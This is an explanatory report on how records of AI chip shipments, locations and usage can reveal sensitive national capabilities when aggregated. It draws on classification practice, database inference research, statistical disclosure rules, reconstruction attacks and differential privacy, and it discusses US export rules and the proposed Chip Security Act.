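# Aggregation and the mosaic effect in records of AI chips and their use

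## What the records contain and why their number matters

AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States restricts the export of AI chips, and enforcing the restriction requires records of shipments, buyers, the buildings where chips end up and perhaps, in time, the work the chips do. Compute monitoring data are records of where AI chips are, who holds them and how they are used. A rival state would learn almost nothing from one such record, but from many thousands together it could learn where a country's computing power is, who controls it and how fast it is growing. This is usually called the mosaic effect, in which records taken together disclose something that none of them discloses alone.

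Officials who classify documents faced this problem long before AI chips existed. A note in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (Quist, 1991) repeats a hypothetical case that E. Smith discussed in 1982 in the journal of the classification managers' professional society. In this case, the location of one American missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all the silos, say 500 of them, are classified. The note leaves open whether a list of 23, 498 or 499 locations would be classified.

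The silo case is awkward because no single silo turns a harmless list into a secret one. Quist, a classification officer at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge K-25 site, held that if the full picture needs protection, at least one piece of it does too, and the classifier should find that piece. This is good advice for a drawing in which one corner shows the part that matters, but it helps less with silos, which are more or less interchangeable, and even less with AI chips. Quist also quotes a 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin on interchangeable records of production, processing and shipping. Each record covered so small a quantity or so short a period that officials treated it as unclassified or nearly so, but the bulletin warned that enough of them would reveal totals that mattered to the programme. Its remedy was to give a higher classification to so many of the individual records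 that the rest would be too few to reveal those totals. That works only if somebody knows how many records are enough to be revealing, and no known study has measured this for AI chips.

### The fields of a record

A chip register is a database of AI chips or clusters, with their owners and locations. A full entry would have an identifier, owner, site and date, plus a quantity if it covers a batch. A usage record, which describes what chips did over time, would add the power they drew, the hours they ran and the type of workload.

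Some of these fields can mean different things. The identifier may be a serial number on a sticker or a cryptographic key inside the chip, and the sticker is much easier to fake. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro used dummy servers with copied labels to stand in for machines already smuggled to China. "Owner" can mean the buyer, the company that runs the data centre or the customer who rents time on the chips. Nvidia sells partly through distributors, who sell to resellers, so the first name on the paperwork is often none of the three. "Site" can mean a country, a building or a position in a rack. The granularity of a record is how detailed it is about place, time, owner and quantity, and it can differ enormously between two registers with the same column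 headings.

### What governments and companies collect now

The US government already has the quantities, dates and first destinations of chip exports. Exporters file shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and three agencies can read the filings: the Census Bureau, Customs and Border Protection, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The government keeps the filings from the public for commercial and national-security reasons. BIS also has quantities and end users from licence applications. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it lacks a current picture, since these documents record cumulative shipments and the general record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventory logs. Companies hold more detailed information in invoices, carrier tracking data, warehouse receiving reports and rack-level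 inventories. An adversary who wanted all of it would have to get it from a great many firms.

One US programme required inventories. Data centre operators with "validated end user" status had to keep logs and report twice a year. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) explains that BIS has now removed that authorization, so the reporting requirement has presumably ended too.

The measure that removed it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and creates new records. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States on condition that reports are submitted. Lawyers disagree about who must submit them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*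 (2026) places the duty on the exporter, reexporter or transferor, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) places it on the American recipient and describes the reports as monthly.

Under the same rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power in US export rules, to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relying on TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The supplier has to learn who the customers are, who ultimately owns them and how much computing power they get across all linked data centres, which count together towards the threshold. BIS expects suppliers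 to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). As a side effect, exporters' compliance departments will probably build up lists of who rents computing power from whom.

Nvidia probably has the closest thing to a working chip register. Its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets the company verify their identity and location during BIS inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software of all "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning the newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A program on each server collects telemetry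 and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), which adds that Nvidia has not given a starting date or said exactly how it will establish location in an audit. Customers also use the tool to monitor how their chips perform, so it holds at least some usage records as well as identity and location.

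Electricity is a newer subject for chip regulators. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose both GPU imports and power use, according to a passing mention in The Vanguard USA. If the requirement takes that form, one government will hold both figures, which are more informative together. Imports show a site's computing capacity, and power use gives some idea of how much of that capacity is running.

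### What the Chip Security Act would add

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Since then, the plan has been to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cited unnamed people who said that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include it in the final package, with minimal changes. Congress had yet to release that package and vote on it.

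The committee's text gives the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad. Rehman (2026) quotes the text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* but disclaims any legal training. He points out that periodic on-site audits or inventories would meet the requirement, just as location signals would, and that Commerce decides which to use. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations as a further option. These mechanisms would produce very different records. An inventory yields a list of identifiers in a named building on a given day, an attestation might be a single signed page, and a location signal yields a time in milliseconds. So the Act could become law without settling how much an adversary would gain by stealing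 the records.

Accounts differ on whether the signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

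The signals rely on delay-based location verification. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip replies with proof that it holds its built-in key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server by fibre, and a round trip of one millisecond within about 100. The result is a circle on the map, which winding cable routes and processing time make larger. More landmarks narrow the area to the overlap of several circles, but measurements from a single server in Singapore could not distinguish a data centre there from one in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Avellar and Grunewald note that an operator can cheat by slowing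 the replies down, using fast private lines to make a chip seem to be somewhere else, or taking over a landmark server. A chip in a crate does not reply at all. One safeguard they mention is a central register that ties each chip to a declared site. The register would be much more precise than the measurements used to check it, and therefore more worth stealing.

### What exists only as a proposal

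No such central register exists. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS set one up, with serial numbers and ownership records, and use it to pick chips at random for return to a nearby US embassy or consulate within a day or two. They also propose an online platform for inspections. Companies would upload licences, end-use statements, inventories with serial numbers, rack maps and receiving logs beforehand, and inspectors would add geotagged photographs. They value the register as a "single source of truth" that could reveal inconsistencies and patterns of diversion. A foreign intelligence service would value it for the same reason, because it too would be looking for patterns that no single shipment shows.

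To monitor use rather than location, they suggest comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business, and auditing how much computing capacity cloud providers supply to each customer. Foster has said he intends to go further and introduce a bill requiring advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before a chip could connect. Depending on its design, such a system might log every activation.

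| Field | Held or required in December 2026 | If the Chip Security Act passes | Proposed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | Company inventories; Fleet Intelligence | Likely, under inventories or location signals | Central register of serial numbers |
| Owner | End users on export papers; customer checks under the November rule | Depends on the mechanism | Ownership records, including resales where possible |
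| Site | Destination on export papers; location in Fleet Intelligence | Evidence that the chip has not gone to a barred country | Declared site for each chip |
| Date | Shipping and receiving papers | Date of each audit or signal | Inspection histories on a BIS platform |
| Quantity | Cumulative shipments | Count on site, if Commerce chooses inventories | Regular inventory records from all sites |
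| Power drawn | Announced for data centres in Malaysia | No known provision | – |
| Hours used | Possibly in Fleet Intelligence telemetry | No known provision | Audits of capacity supplied to customers |
| Workload type | Declared end use | No known provision | Checks of declared use against line of business |

The lower rows contain the least information, but the November rule has begun to fill the last one. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, from the licence requirement for remote access. A data centre that relies on the exemption will presumably have to show what its chips are doing, even if only through a customer's declaration.

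### Two meanings of "aggregation"

Officials and engineers use "aggregation" for two different operations. A compilation gathers separate records in one place, which adds context while keeping the detail of each. Quist gives the example of a township map that shows the location, size and ownership of every parcel of land, all taken from public records. A chip register would be the same kind of compilation. A summary total, such as the number of chips per country, adds records together and drops their detail. An agency that promises to share "only aggregated data" without saying which it means could still share the full detail of every record.

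Even aggregation in the second sense, which combines records into totals, does not guarantee secrecy. In a country where one company runs every large data centre, the national total is that company's total. The fitness company Strava published a heatmap of its users' combined exercise, without names, and it still outlined military bases. Sometimes the total is itself the secret, as it was for the Atomic Energy Commission. A thief who steals the compiled records can work out every total from them, but usually cannot recover the records from a total alone.

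The mosaic effect is easiest to see in a compilation. Suppose a shipping record shows 200 chips going to an obscure company in an industrial park. On its own, the record shows only that a small firm bought some servers. Fifty such records, with fifty different buyers in the same park within two months, indicate that somebody is assembling a cluster of 10,000 chips and trying to avoid notice, which no single record reveals. US secrecy rules let officials classify a collection like this even when every item in it is unclassified.

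How much an adversary learns from such a collection depends on what it already knows. Quist argued that classifying a compilation of open items is pointless because an adversary can collect and compile the items itself. He considered and rejected an exception for compilations that take great effort to produce. That may be right as a rule for classifying documents, but effort matters when judging the harm from a leak, because a leak that saves a rival a year's work has helped it. Added disclosure is what an adversary learns from a dataset beyond what it already knows or could easily find. Suppose a stolen register has a row for a very large data centre that is already on public maps. The address adds nothing, but the number of chips of each model and the tenant's name may each add a good deal. If another row lists 300 chips in a rented hall inside an ordinary office building, even the address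 is new information.

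## Theory: how harmless records add up, and how totals leak

Records of AI chips can reveal information in combination in at least four ways. Two records may be linked, many may add up to a quantity, a full set may show what is absent, and a series may show change over time. The first two appear in a 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin on production and shipping records, which Quist quotes. A safeguard against one often doesn't protect against another.

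### Four ways in which records add up

The bulletin's example of association is technical data that looks harmless until someone learns which secret programme it belongs to. Suppose an invoice shows that a company called Northfield bought 4,000 chips, and a tender notice shows that Northfield's only customer is a naval laboratory. Neither record is interesting alone, but together they show that the navy can use a 4,000-chip cluster. These two records are enough to establish this, and a thousand more invoices from other companies would add nothing.

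Records can be linked through a field they share, such as a company's name. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in the National Security Agency's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, gives an invented example. Organisation XYZ's specialty, Russian, is confidential, so users without clearance see only "Language" in the database. They also see XYZ's real telephone number. They can use the phone book to find which employee has that number, then find in a table of employees' education that this person's specialty is Russian. Every step uses unclassified data. Addresses, serial numbers and tax numbers could link records in a chip register in the same way. Deleting the owner's name from a row protects little if the address stays and anyone can look up the owner in a public land registry.

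Quantity works differently, because no particular record matters. Suppose a freight forwarder has 1,500 shipping papers from one year, each for 64 chips. One paper shows only that somebody bought a few servers, but together they show that 96,000 chips arrived, or 8,000 a month. The bulletin mentions rates as well as quantities, presumably because a rate lets a rival estimate future arrivals. A rival also learns the total gradually. With 750 of the papers, it knows that at least 48,000 chips arrived, and if it has reason to think it holds about half of the papers, it can estimate the total by doubling that figure.

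Serial numbers can greatly reduce the number of records needed to estimate a total. If a manufacturer numbers its chips consecutively from one, anyone who sees a random sample of k numbers, the highest of which is m, can estimate the total as m + m/k − 1. Twenty numbers with a highest value of 47,600 give an estimate of 49,979, with a typical error of about 5%. Allied statisticians estimated German tank production this way during the Second World War. The Commission's remedy of leaving too few records visible to reveal the total would here mean hiding almost every serial number, because twenty are enough.

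Completeness is the third mechanism. Quist cites guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a compilation of unclassified items may be classified if its completeness is itself sensitive. A partial list of 300 data centres with AI chips leaves a rival in doubt about every other large building in the country. If the rival knows the list is complete, it can rule out all the other buildings and direct its satellites and agents elsewhere. If the government has quietly removed its military sites, the list may even help reveal them, since a building with an 80-megawatt electricity supply and no entry stands out.

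Rules about completeness are hard to apply. Quist describes guides for communications-security equipment that left single inventory reports unclassified but classified any "substantially complete" list of the equipment at a facility. He asks whether that means 75%, 85%, 95% or 99%, and points out that picking the figure is a new classification decision, which ordinary users of such a guide have no authority to make.

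The clearest precedent on change over time is a 1978 case about the memoranda of the National Security Council, the US president's forum for foreign and defence policy. Somebody had requested a list of the memoranda's titles, many of which were unclassified. The Council's staff secretary swore that the unclassified titles taken together would show a foreign analyst which issues worried the government and how it reacted to events. The court allowed the Council to withhold the list, but left room for a later request for the unclassified titles in scrambled order. At least part of the sensitivity therefore lay in the titles' dates and order.

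Electricity readings add up in the same way. One monthly figure of 60 megawatts gives a rough idea of a data centre's size. A year of figures that stay near 25 megawatts until March, jump to 60 and fall back in July suggests a large training run, or perhaps a tenant who came and went. If power use at three other sites rises and falls in the same months, a single project spread over all four becomes more likely. Anyone who compared two editions of a chip register could also see which owners were buying chips and which sites were losing them.

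### Inference and aggregation in database security

Computer scientists ran into these problems in the 1980s, when the US military wanted databases that people with different security clearances could share. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues summarised the work in *Inference and Aggregation Issues in Secure Database Management Systems*, a report for the National Computer Security Center. The inference problem is that users can deduce secret information from data they are allowed to see. The aggregation problem arises when a collection of items needs a higher classification than any item in it. The standard example, which the report credits to Teresa Lunt (1989), is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified even though none of its individual entries are.

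The report uses Thomas Hinke's 1988 term "cardinal aggregation" for cases like the phone book, where the records are all of one kind and their number matters. In association, by contrast, facts of different kinds become sensitive when someone connects them. Designers can control association fairly well. For example, they could leave a table of companies and a table of sites open, and restrict access to a third table that lists which company occupies which site. Ashby and colleagues knew of no effective mechanism for controlling cardinal aggregation, and they note that some researchers thought the policies behind it unsound.

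The problem is hard partly because it is not obvious what the phone book protects. It might be the agency's total size, the number of people in each office, the names of a few special employees or the skills on the staff. An agency that wants to hide its size has to worry about anyone who can count half of the entries, while one that wants to hide a dozen people could release nearly all the others. Likewise, the number of rows of a chip register that can safely be released depends on whether the secret is national capacity, the location of the largest clusters or the identity of a few military tenants.

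Withholding the protected data may not be enough, because other data can stand in for it. Ashby and colleagues discuss the Army's list of its units, which is classified even though each unit on it is unclassified. If the secret is fighting strength, an adversary might still estimate it from the communications units when the combat units are withheld. Deliveries of transformers and cooling equipment might similarly stand in for records of chips.

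Some officials set a numerical threshold anyway. At a 1991 workshop, whose papers are collected in *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns, 1993), Victoria Ashby described the many classification guides she had read. For some Army systems, a set of more than five records was secret while a smaller set was unclassified, and any sum or average over more than five records was also secret. Participants discussed capping every calculation at five records, banning improvised queries, and raising an alarm when a user asked for too many. But a user could get round a cap on each query by asking for five records on Monday and another five on Tuesday. Some participants also felt that the rule protected the wrong thing, because the secret was what a person could infer from the records. Ashby had found another case closer to export control, in which individual cargo movements were unclassified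 but the plan behind them was classified.

*Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) argues that it should be possible to specify particular secrets in a database and protect them from too much disclosure. For a chip register, that would mean defining a secret such as "the total computing power of the five largest sites" and tracking how much of it each user had already seen. Limiting the number of rows per user would be cruder, because it would count a row for 100,000 chips the same as a row for 40.

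Inference is harder to control when an adversary can use information from outside the database. Many researchers assumed a closed world, in which everything relevant to an inference is in the database. In a paper in Burns's volume, Sushil Jajodia says this assumption makes the problem manageable, but nobody can determine exactly what a user knows. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel, in the same volume, suggest giving a difficulty score to each assumption and each step of reasoning that an attacker would need. The secret would count as safe if even the easiest route to it had a high enough total score. This is close to measuring added disclosure, though somebody would still have to set the scores.

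Sometimes the leak is small enough to accept. Jajodia gives the example of a plane whose destination is secret but whose fuel load is not. The fuel load narrows down the possible destinations, but if many of them need the same amount, it may not be worth giving everyone who fuels the plane a security clearance. A data centre's power draw similarly narrows down the number and model of its chips, by an amount that depends on what else a rival knows about the building.

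### The condition in symbols

Let V(S) be the value of a set of records S to an adversary, meaning how much better it can act with those records than without them, given what it already knows. The records show the mosaic effect when

V(S) > Σ V({i}),

where the sum runs over every record i in S. In words, the set is worth more than its members would be if a different adversary held each one. Ashby and colleagues make the same point without symbols when they say that information gains value when it is gathered together and structured to show how the pieces relate. They meant it as a reason to build databases.

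If the Northfield invoice and the tender notice are each worth 0 alone but 10 together, the condition holds, since 10 is more than 0 + 0. Quist's argument that harmless items can only add up to zero damage depends on values being additive, which is the point in dispute. Records can also be worth less together than the sum of their separate values. A second copy of the invoice adds nothing for somebody who has the first, and 10,000 serial numbers from one hall all give the same location. A large register would contain many combinations of both kinds, so its value need not rise faster than its length.

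The adversary's prior knowledge can make the effect disappear. Suppose the rival already has the tender notice. The invoice alone is now worth 10, the notice is worth 0, and the pair is worth 10, which is no more than the sum of the two. The invoice has gone from harmless to harmful even though its contents are the same. An official who judges records one at a time would notice this only if they knew what the rival holds.

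The notation can also be used to work out how many interchangeable records the owner has to withhold. Suppose damage begins once V(S) reaches some level t, and any m of the N records are enough to reach it. The owner then has to withhold at least N − m + 1 records. With 500 records, that is 101 if m is 400 and 451 if m is 50. Withholding 451 leaves the register hardly usable by the people it was built for. The notation doesn't determine m, which depends on what the adversary wants to do.

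### Totals with few contributors

An agency can avoid some of this by releasing only summary totals. Statistical offices have long published totals for industries in which one or two companies dominate, and many of them use the p% rule to decide which totals to hold back. Take a total T whose two largest contributors account for x1 and x2. The total is unsafe if

T − x1 − x2 < (p/100) · x1.

The rule is based on the case where the second-largest company tries to estimate the largest company's figure, x1. It knows its own figure, x2, so it subtracts x2 from the total, T, and uses the result as its estimate. The estimate is too high by T − x1 − x2, the combined figure for all the other companies. Under the rule, the estimate is too accurate if this error is less than p% of x1.

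Suppose a country has three operators of AI data centres, with 100,000, 60,000 and 5,000 chips, and its government publishes the total of 165,000. With p = 10, the remainder after subtracting the two largest fleets would have to be at least 10,000, but it is 5,000, so the total fails the rule. The second operator can subtract its own 60,000 chips from the total and estimate the largest fleet at 105,000, which is 5% too high. No other single operator can estimate a competitor's fleet as accurately. The largest operator can estimate the second's fleet at 65,000, which is about 8% too high, and the smallest can only tell that the largest has at most 160,000, which is 60% too high. The rule covers the worst case because it checks how closely the second operator can estimate the largest fleet.

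The government could merge the total with a neighbouring country's, or include more small operators, until the remainder reached 10,000. Even then, the rule's protection would depend on the snooper knowing little about the other operators. If the second operator knew from trade gossip that the smallest had between 4,000 and 6,000 chips, it could place the leader between 99,000 and 101,000. A foreign state that was not one of the three operators could estimate the second operator's fleet from satellite pictures and do the same subtraction, though any error in that estimate would carry over into its figure for the leader. Statisticians designed the rule to protect one company's figures from another, not to determine whether the total of 165,000 should itself be public.

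### Subtracting one total from another

Totals that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In March, nine operators in a province have 48,200 chips between them, and the two largest have 9,000 and 8,000. In April a tenth operator opens, and the total rises to 64,584. Both totals easily pass the p% rule. The operators outside the two largest hold 31,200 chips in March, when the rule requires 900, and 39,200 in April, when it requires about 1,640. But anyone who has both months' bulletins and has read about the opening can subtract the March total from the April total and learn that the new operator has 16,384 chips. That is exactly 2,048 servers of eight chips each, which suggests that the figure is right and may also indicate how the cluster is laid out.

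This method, called differencing, is exact only if the other nine operators' combined fleet stays the same size. If that fleet might have grown or shrunk by as much as 500 chips in the month, the answer is accurate to within 500, or about 3%. Rounding both totals to the nearest thousand gives 48,000 and 65,000. This hides little except the tidy number of servers, because it still puts the new operator between 16,000 and 18,000 chips.

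Totals can overlap by place or category as well as over time. If a government withholds one province's figure, readers can recover it by subtracting the other provinces' figures from the national total, so an office that withholds one total usually has to withhold a second to protect it. Subtracting "AI chips in commercial use" from "all AI chips" would give the number of government chips. Two agencies could reveal a figure this way without noticing, by each publishing a total that was harmless on its own.

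### Reconstruction from inexact answers

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, showed that blurring totals slightly does not protect the records behind them if people can ask for enough totals. They modelled a database as a string of n secret bits, each 0 or 1. A query picks some of the records and asks how many of their bits are 1, and the database returns a slightly wrong number. With enough of these answers, an attacker can recover most of the string, which statisticians call reconstruction.

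Suppose a rival has a public list of 100 data centres and wants to know which of them hold export-controlled chips. A ministry will say how many sites in a group hold such chips, for example among sites above 50 megawatts that opened after 2024, but it shifts each count by up to five. It does not allow questions about named sites. The rival asks about every possible group, then looks for any way of marking each of the 100 sites yes or no that is consistent with all the answers, and at least one must exist because the true marking is consistent with them.

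Any assignment the rival finds is right for at least 80 sites. Suppose one were wrong for 21. At least 11 of the mistakes would go in the same direction, so say that 11 sites have the chips and the rival has marked them all "no". One of the rival's questions was about exactly those 11 sites. The true answer was 11, so the ministry must have replied with at least 6. The rival's assignment implies an answer of 0, which is consistent only with replies of up to 5, so the rival would have rejected it. In general, if every reply is within αn of the truth, the rival gets at most 4αn of the bits wrong, however the ministry chose its errors.

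This attack needs 2^n questions, which is more than 10^30 for 100 sites, so Dinur and Nissim gave a second attack that needs a number roughly proportional to n. The rival asks about random groups of sites, uses linear programming, a fast standard method, to find values between 0 and 1 that are consistent with the replies, and then rounds each value to 0 or 1. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* that this works only if the errors are well below √n. Ignoring constants, √n is 10 for 100 sites and 100 for 10,000 sites, so the error needed to stop the attack falls from 10% of the list to 1% as the list grows.

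The secrets can also be numbers, such as how many chips each site has. Suppose 1,000 sites hold two million chips in total, and the ministry rounds every answer to the nearest thousand. Each answer is then off by at most 500, a quarter of the average site's chips. The first theorem implies that a rival who could ask every question would estimate the sites' counts with errors totaling at most 2,000 chips, or 0.1% of all the chips. If the rival asked only a practical number of random questions, the second theorem implies a typical error per site of about 16 chips times a constant that the theorem does not specify.

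The amount of noise needed depends heavily on the form of the questions. According to Cohen and colleagues, the √n limit does not apply to some kinds, including histograms, in which each record falls into one box. A plain table of chips per province is a histogram, and an agency could protect it with much less noise. But a statistical series that breaks sites down by every combination of province, owner's nationality, cooling type and year of opening supplies the overlapping groups that the attack needs. Researchers have since carried out reconstruction on real data, which shows that the danger is practical as well as theoretical.

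Cohen and colleagues also warn that statistics can resist reconstruction and still reveal secrets. Suppose the ministry computes all its statistics from a random half of the sites and doubles the results. No attacker can recover 75% of the secrets, because half of them never entered the calculation, but the ministry may still be exposing every site in the half it used.

*Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* (Dwork and Nissim, 2004) explores limiting leaks by answering fewer questions. The earlier result required heavy noise only if the number of queries was not small compared with the size of the database, and Dwork and Nissim noted that as databases grew, it was becoming realistic to keep the number of queries comparatively small. This helps a census of millions much more than a register of data centres, since a country may have only a few hundred large ones,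 and a monthly bulletin with 20 tables would contain more totals than that within two years. Counting each chip as a record makes the database larger, but the chips in one hall share an owner, a site and usually a purpose, so the number of separate facts to protect is far smaller than the number of records.

### How privacy loss accumulates

Work on these attacks led to differential privacy, which limits how much any published result can depend on one record. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in a single record. A method M of producing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs O,

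Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

When ε is small, the published figures would have been almost as likely if the record had been absent or different, so a reader can learn little about the record from them. The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise with an average size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the count.

If an agency makes several releases with privacy losses ε1, ε2 and so on, the total loss is at most ε1 + ε2 + … . A monthly total with ε = 0.1 can shift the odds of any fact about one record by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. After a year the bound is e^1.2, about 3.3, and after five years it is e^6, about 400, which is almost no protection. More refined accounting gives a bound that grows more slowly but has a small chance of failing, and the loss still accumulates. To keep the guarantee meaningful, an agency has to set a limit on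 the total loss and stop publishing when it reaches that limit, or publish noisier figures from the start.

The protection that differential privacy gives chip data depends on what counts as one record. If a record is a single chip, then Δ = 1, and with ε = 0.1 the average noise is 10 chips. That would hardly affect a national total of 165,000, but it would hide only whether a particular chip was in the country, which is of no interest to an intelligence service. The privacy loss for a group of records is the sum of the losses for its members, so a cluster of 10,000 chips has a bound of e^1000, which is effectively no limit. If a record is instead an operator with up to 100,000 chips, then Δ = 100,000 and the average noise is a million chips, six times the total that the agency wants to publish. Differential privacy works best when each record is a small part of the total, but a single operator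 can hold a large share of a country's AI chips.

### Learning about a record and profiting from it

A real register would only partly meet the assumptions behind these results. The reconstruction theorems assume that the attacker knows everything about the sites except the secret and can ask very flexible questions. They also assume that the records are true, but smugglers have reasons to submit false ones. Differential privacy requires no assumption about what the attacker knows, but it requires the agency to define a record correctly and to count every release, including those by other agencies that hold the same data.

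None of the theorems includes anything like V. They measure reconstruction by the number of records an attacker gets right, and every record counts equally. In the example of 100 data centres, suppose that only ten hold controlled chips. A rival that marks every site "no" is right about 90 of them, which beats the theorem's guarantee of 80, but it has learned nothing. A rival that gets just one record right may still have learned a great deal if that record describes the cluster a country uses to design its missiles.

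Differential privacy comes closer to answering a strategist's question, because it limits how much the releases can change a rival's belief. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a data centre works for the military. A year of monthly releases, each with ε = 0.1 and treating the data centre as one record, could raise that to about 27% at most. The mathematics doesn't determine whether 27% is dangerous, because that depends on what the rival might do next. It would be ample reason to point a satellite at the building, but a poor reason to bomb it.

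The definition also deliberately leaves facts about the whole population unprotected, because people publish statistics to let others learn such facts. A hospital that reports how many of its patients smoke intends to reveal that number. But a government worried about its rivals may want to hide the same kind of number, such as how many chips the country has or how fast the total is growing. A release can satisfy ε-differential privacy for every operator in the country and still reveal those figures.

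## How US secrecy law treats compilations

US officials can hide such figures by classifying the records behind them under Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009). Section 1.7(e) allows them to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the individual items do not, and if that association meets the order's ordinary standards for classification. This is called classification by compilation.

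Under those standards, an official with classification authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, have produced it, or have had it produced. The subject must fall into one of eight categories. The two that fit AI chips best are technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of installations and infrastructure. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is classified as Confidential if that expected damage is neither serious nor exceptionally grave, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. An official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified.

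Suppose BIS holds the fifty shipping records from the industrial park in one file. Together they reveal a 10,000-chip cluster, which no single record shows. Whether officials may classify the file depends on what a rival could do with that information. Officials could easily describe the damage from disclosure if the cluster belonged to a weapons laboratory, but they would struggle to do so if it belonged to an online retailer.

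It is less clear whether a bare total counts as an "association or relationship". A count of all the chips in a country does not connect one thing with another in the way that an invoice and a tender notice do. But the rules that implement the order use broader language. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions and limitations* refers to "a new aspect of information", and the Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) refers to "something new". A total that cannot be found in any single record fits both descriptions.

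The order was still in force in August 2026, and no replacement is known. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the executive branch, named the order as the source of the rules in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

### How officials apply the test

If existing guidance covers a combination of records, the person preparing the document applies that guidance. If the combination reveals something new, that person has to refer it to an official with original classification authority. So a BIS analyst who merged export filings with electricity data and noticed an undeclared cluster could not classify the finding alone. The analyst would have to send the file to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it, and protect the file until then.

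An official who classifies a compilation need not write down the expected damage at the time. ISOO's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), a directive that binds all executive agencies, requires only that the official be able to justify the decision in writing if someone later challenges it or demands access. A chip register could therefore stay secret for years before anyone had to explain in writing what it reveals.

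The Defense Department's 2025 manual sets stricter rules for the department's own officials, whose classification guides must make clear which combinations of information are classified, at what level and for how long. Officials should avoid classifying a collection of data merely because it is large, unless they can explain the damage that disclosure could cause. The manual describes a proper case as one in which the whole is greater than the sum of its parts, which is the condition for the mosaic effect.

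Earlier instructions gave more weight to volume. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a dozen Navy instructions issued in July 2008 directed classifiers to consider compilation because Navy networks and websites held so much data. The two positions are compatible if volume is a reason to check whether a compilation reveals anything new, but not to assume that it does.

Under the manual, officials cannot classify an unmodified commercial product, even when it is a critical part of a secret system. They can classify its connection with a particular programme, and the manual gives common integrated circuits as an example. The chips themselves would therefore not make a count of ordinary Nvidia chips secret, but a record linking them to a missile project might be secret. The manual also has a checklist of facts that may deserve protection, including quantities, delivery rates,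 locations and power requirements. Compute monitoring data typically includes these fields, though the checklist is meant for defence programmes and the Commerce Department is responsible for chip exports.

A classified compilation is awkward to use because people often need only a small part of it. Another manual from the Department of Defense (2012) requires anyone who extracts information from such a document to consult the attached explanation, and to contact the originator if the explanation is not enough. An inspector who needs one row of a chip register, covering one hall, could probably extract it as unclassified. But the explanation would also have to cover extracts of 20 or 2,000 rows, and its writer would face the same difficulty as with the missile silos.

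### The disagreement among classifiers

Quist wrote in 1991 under an earlier order, from 1982. His rule was that a compilation should stay unclassified if its components and their context are all unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance. An expert who selects the reliable measurements from a mass of data adds substance, as does a reviewer who comments on their accuracy. A clerk who alphabetizes a list of names does not, even if the list is useful.

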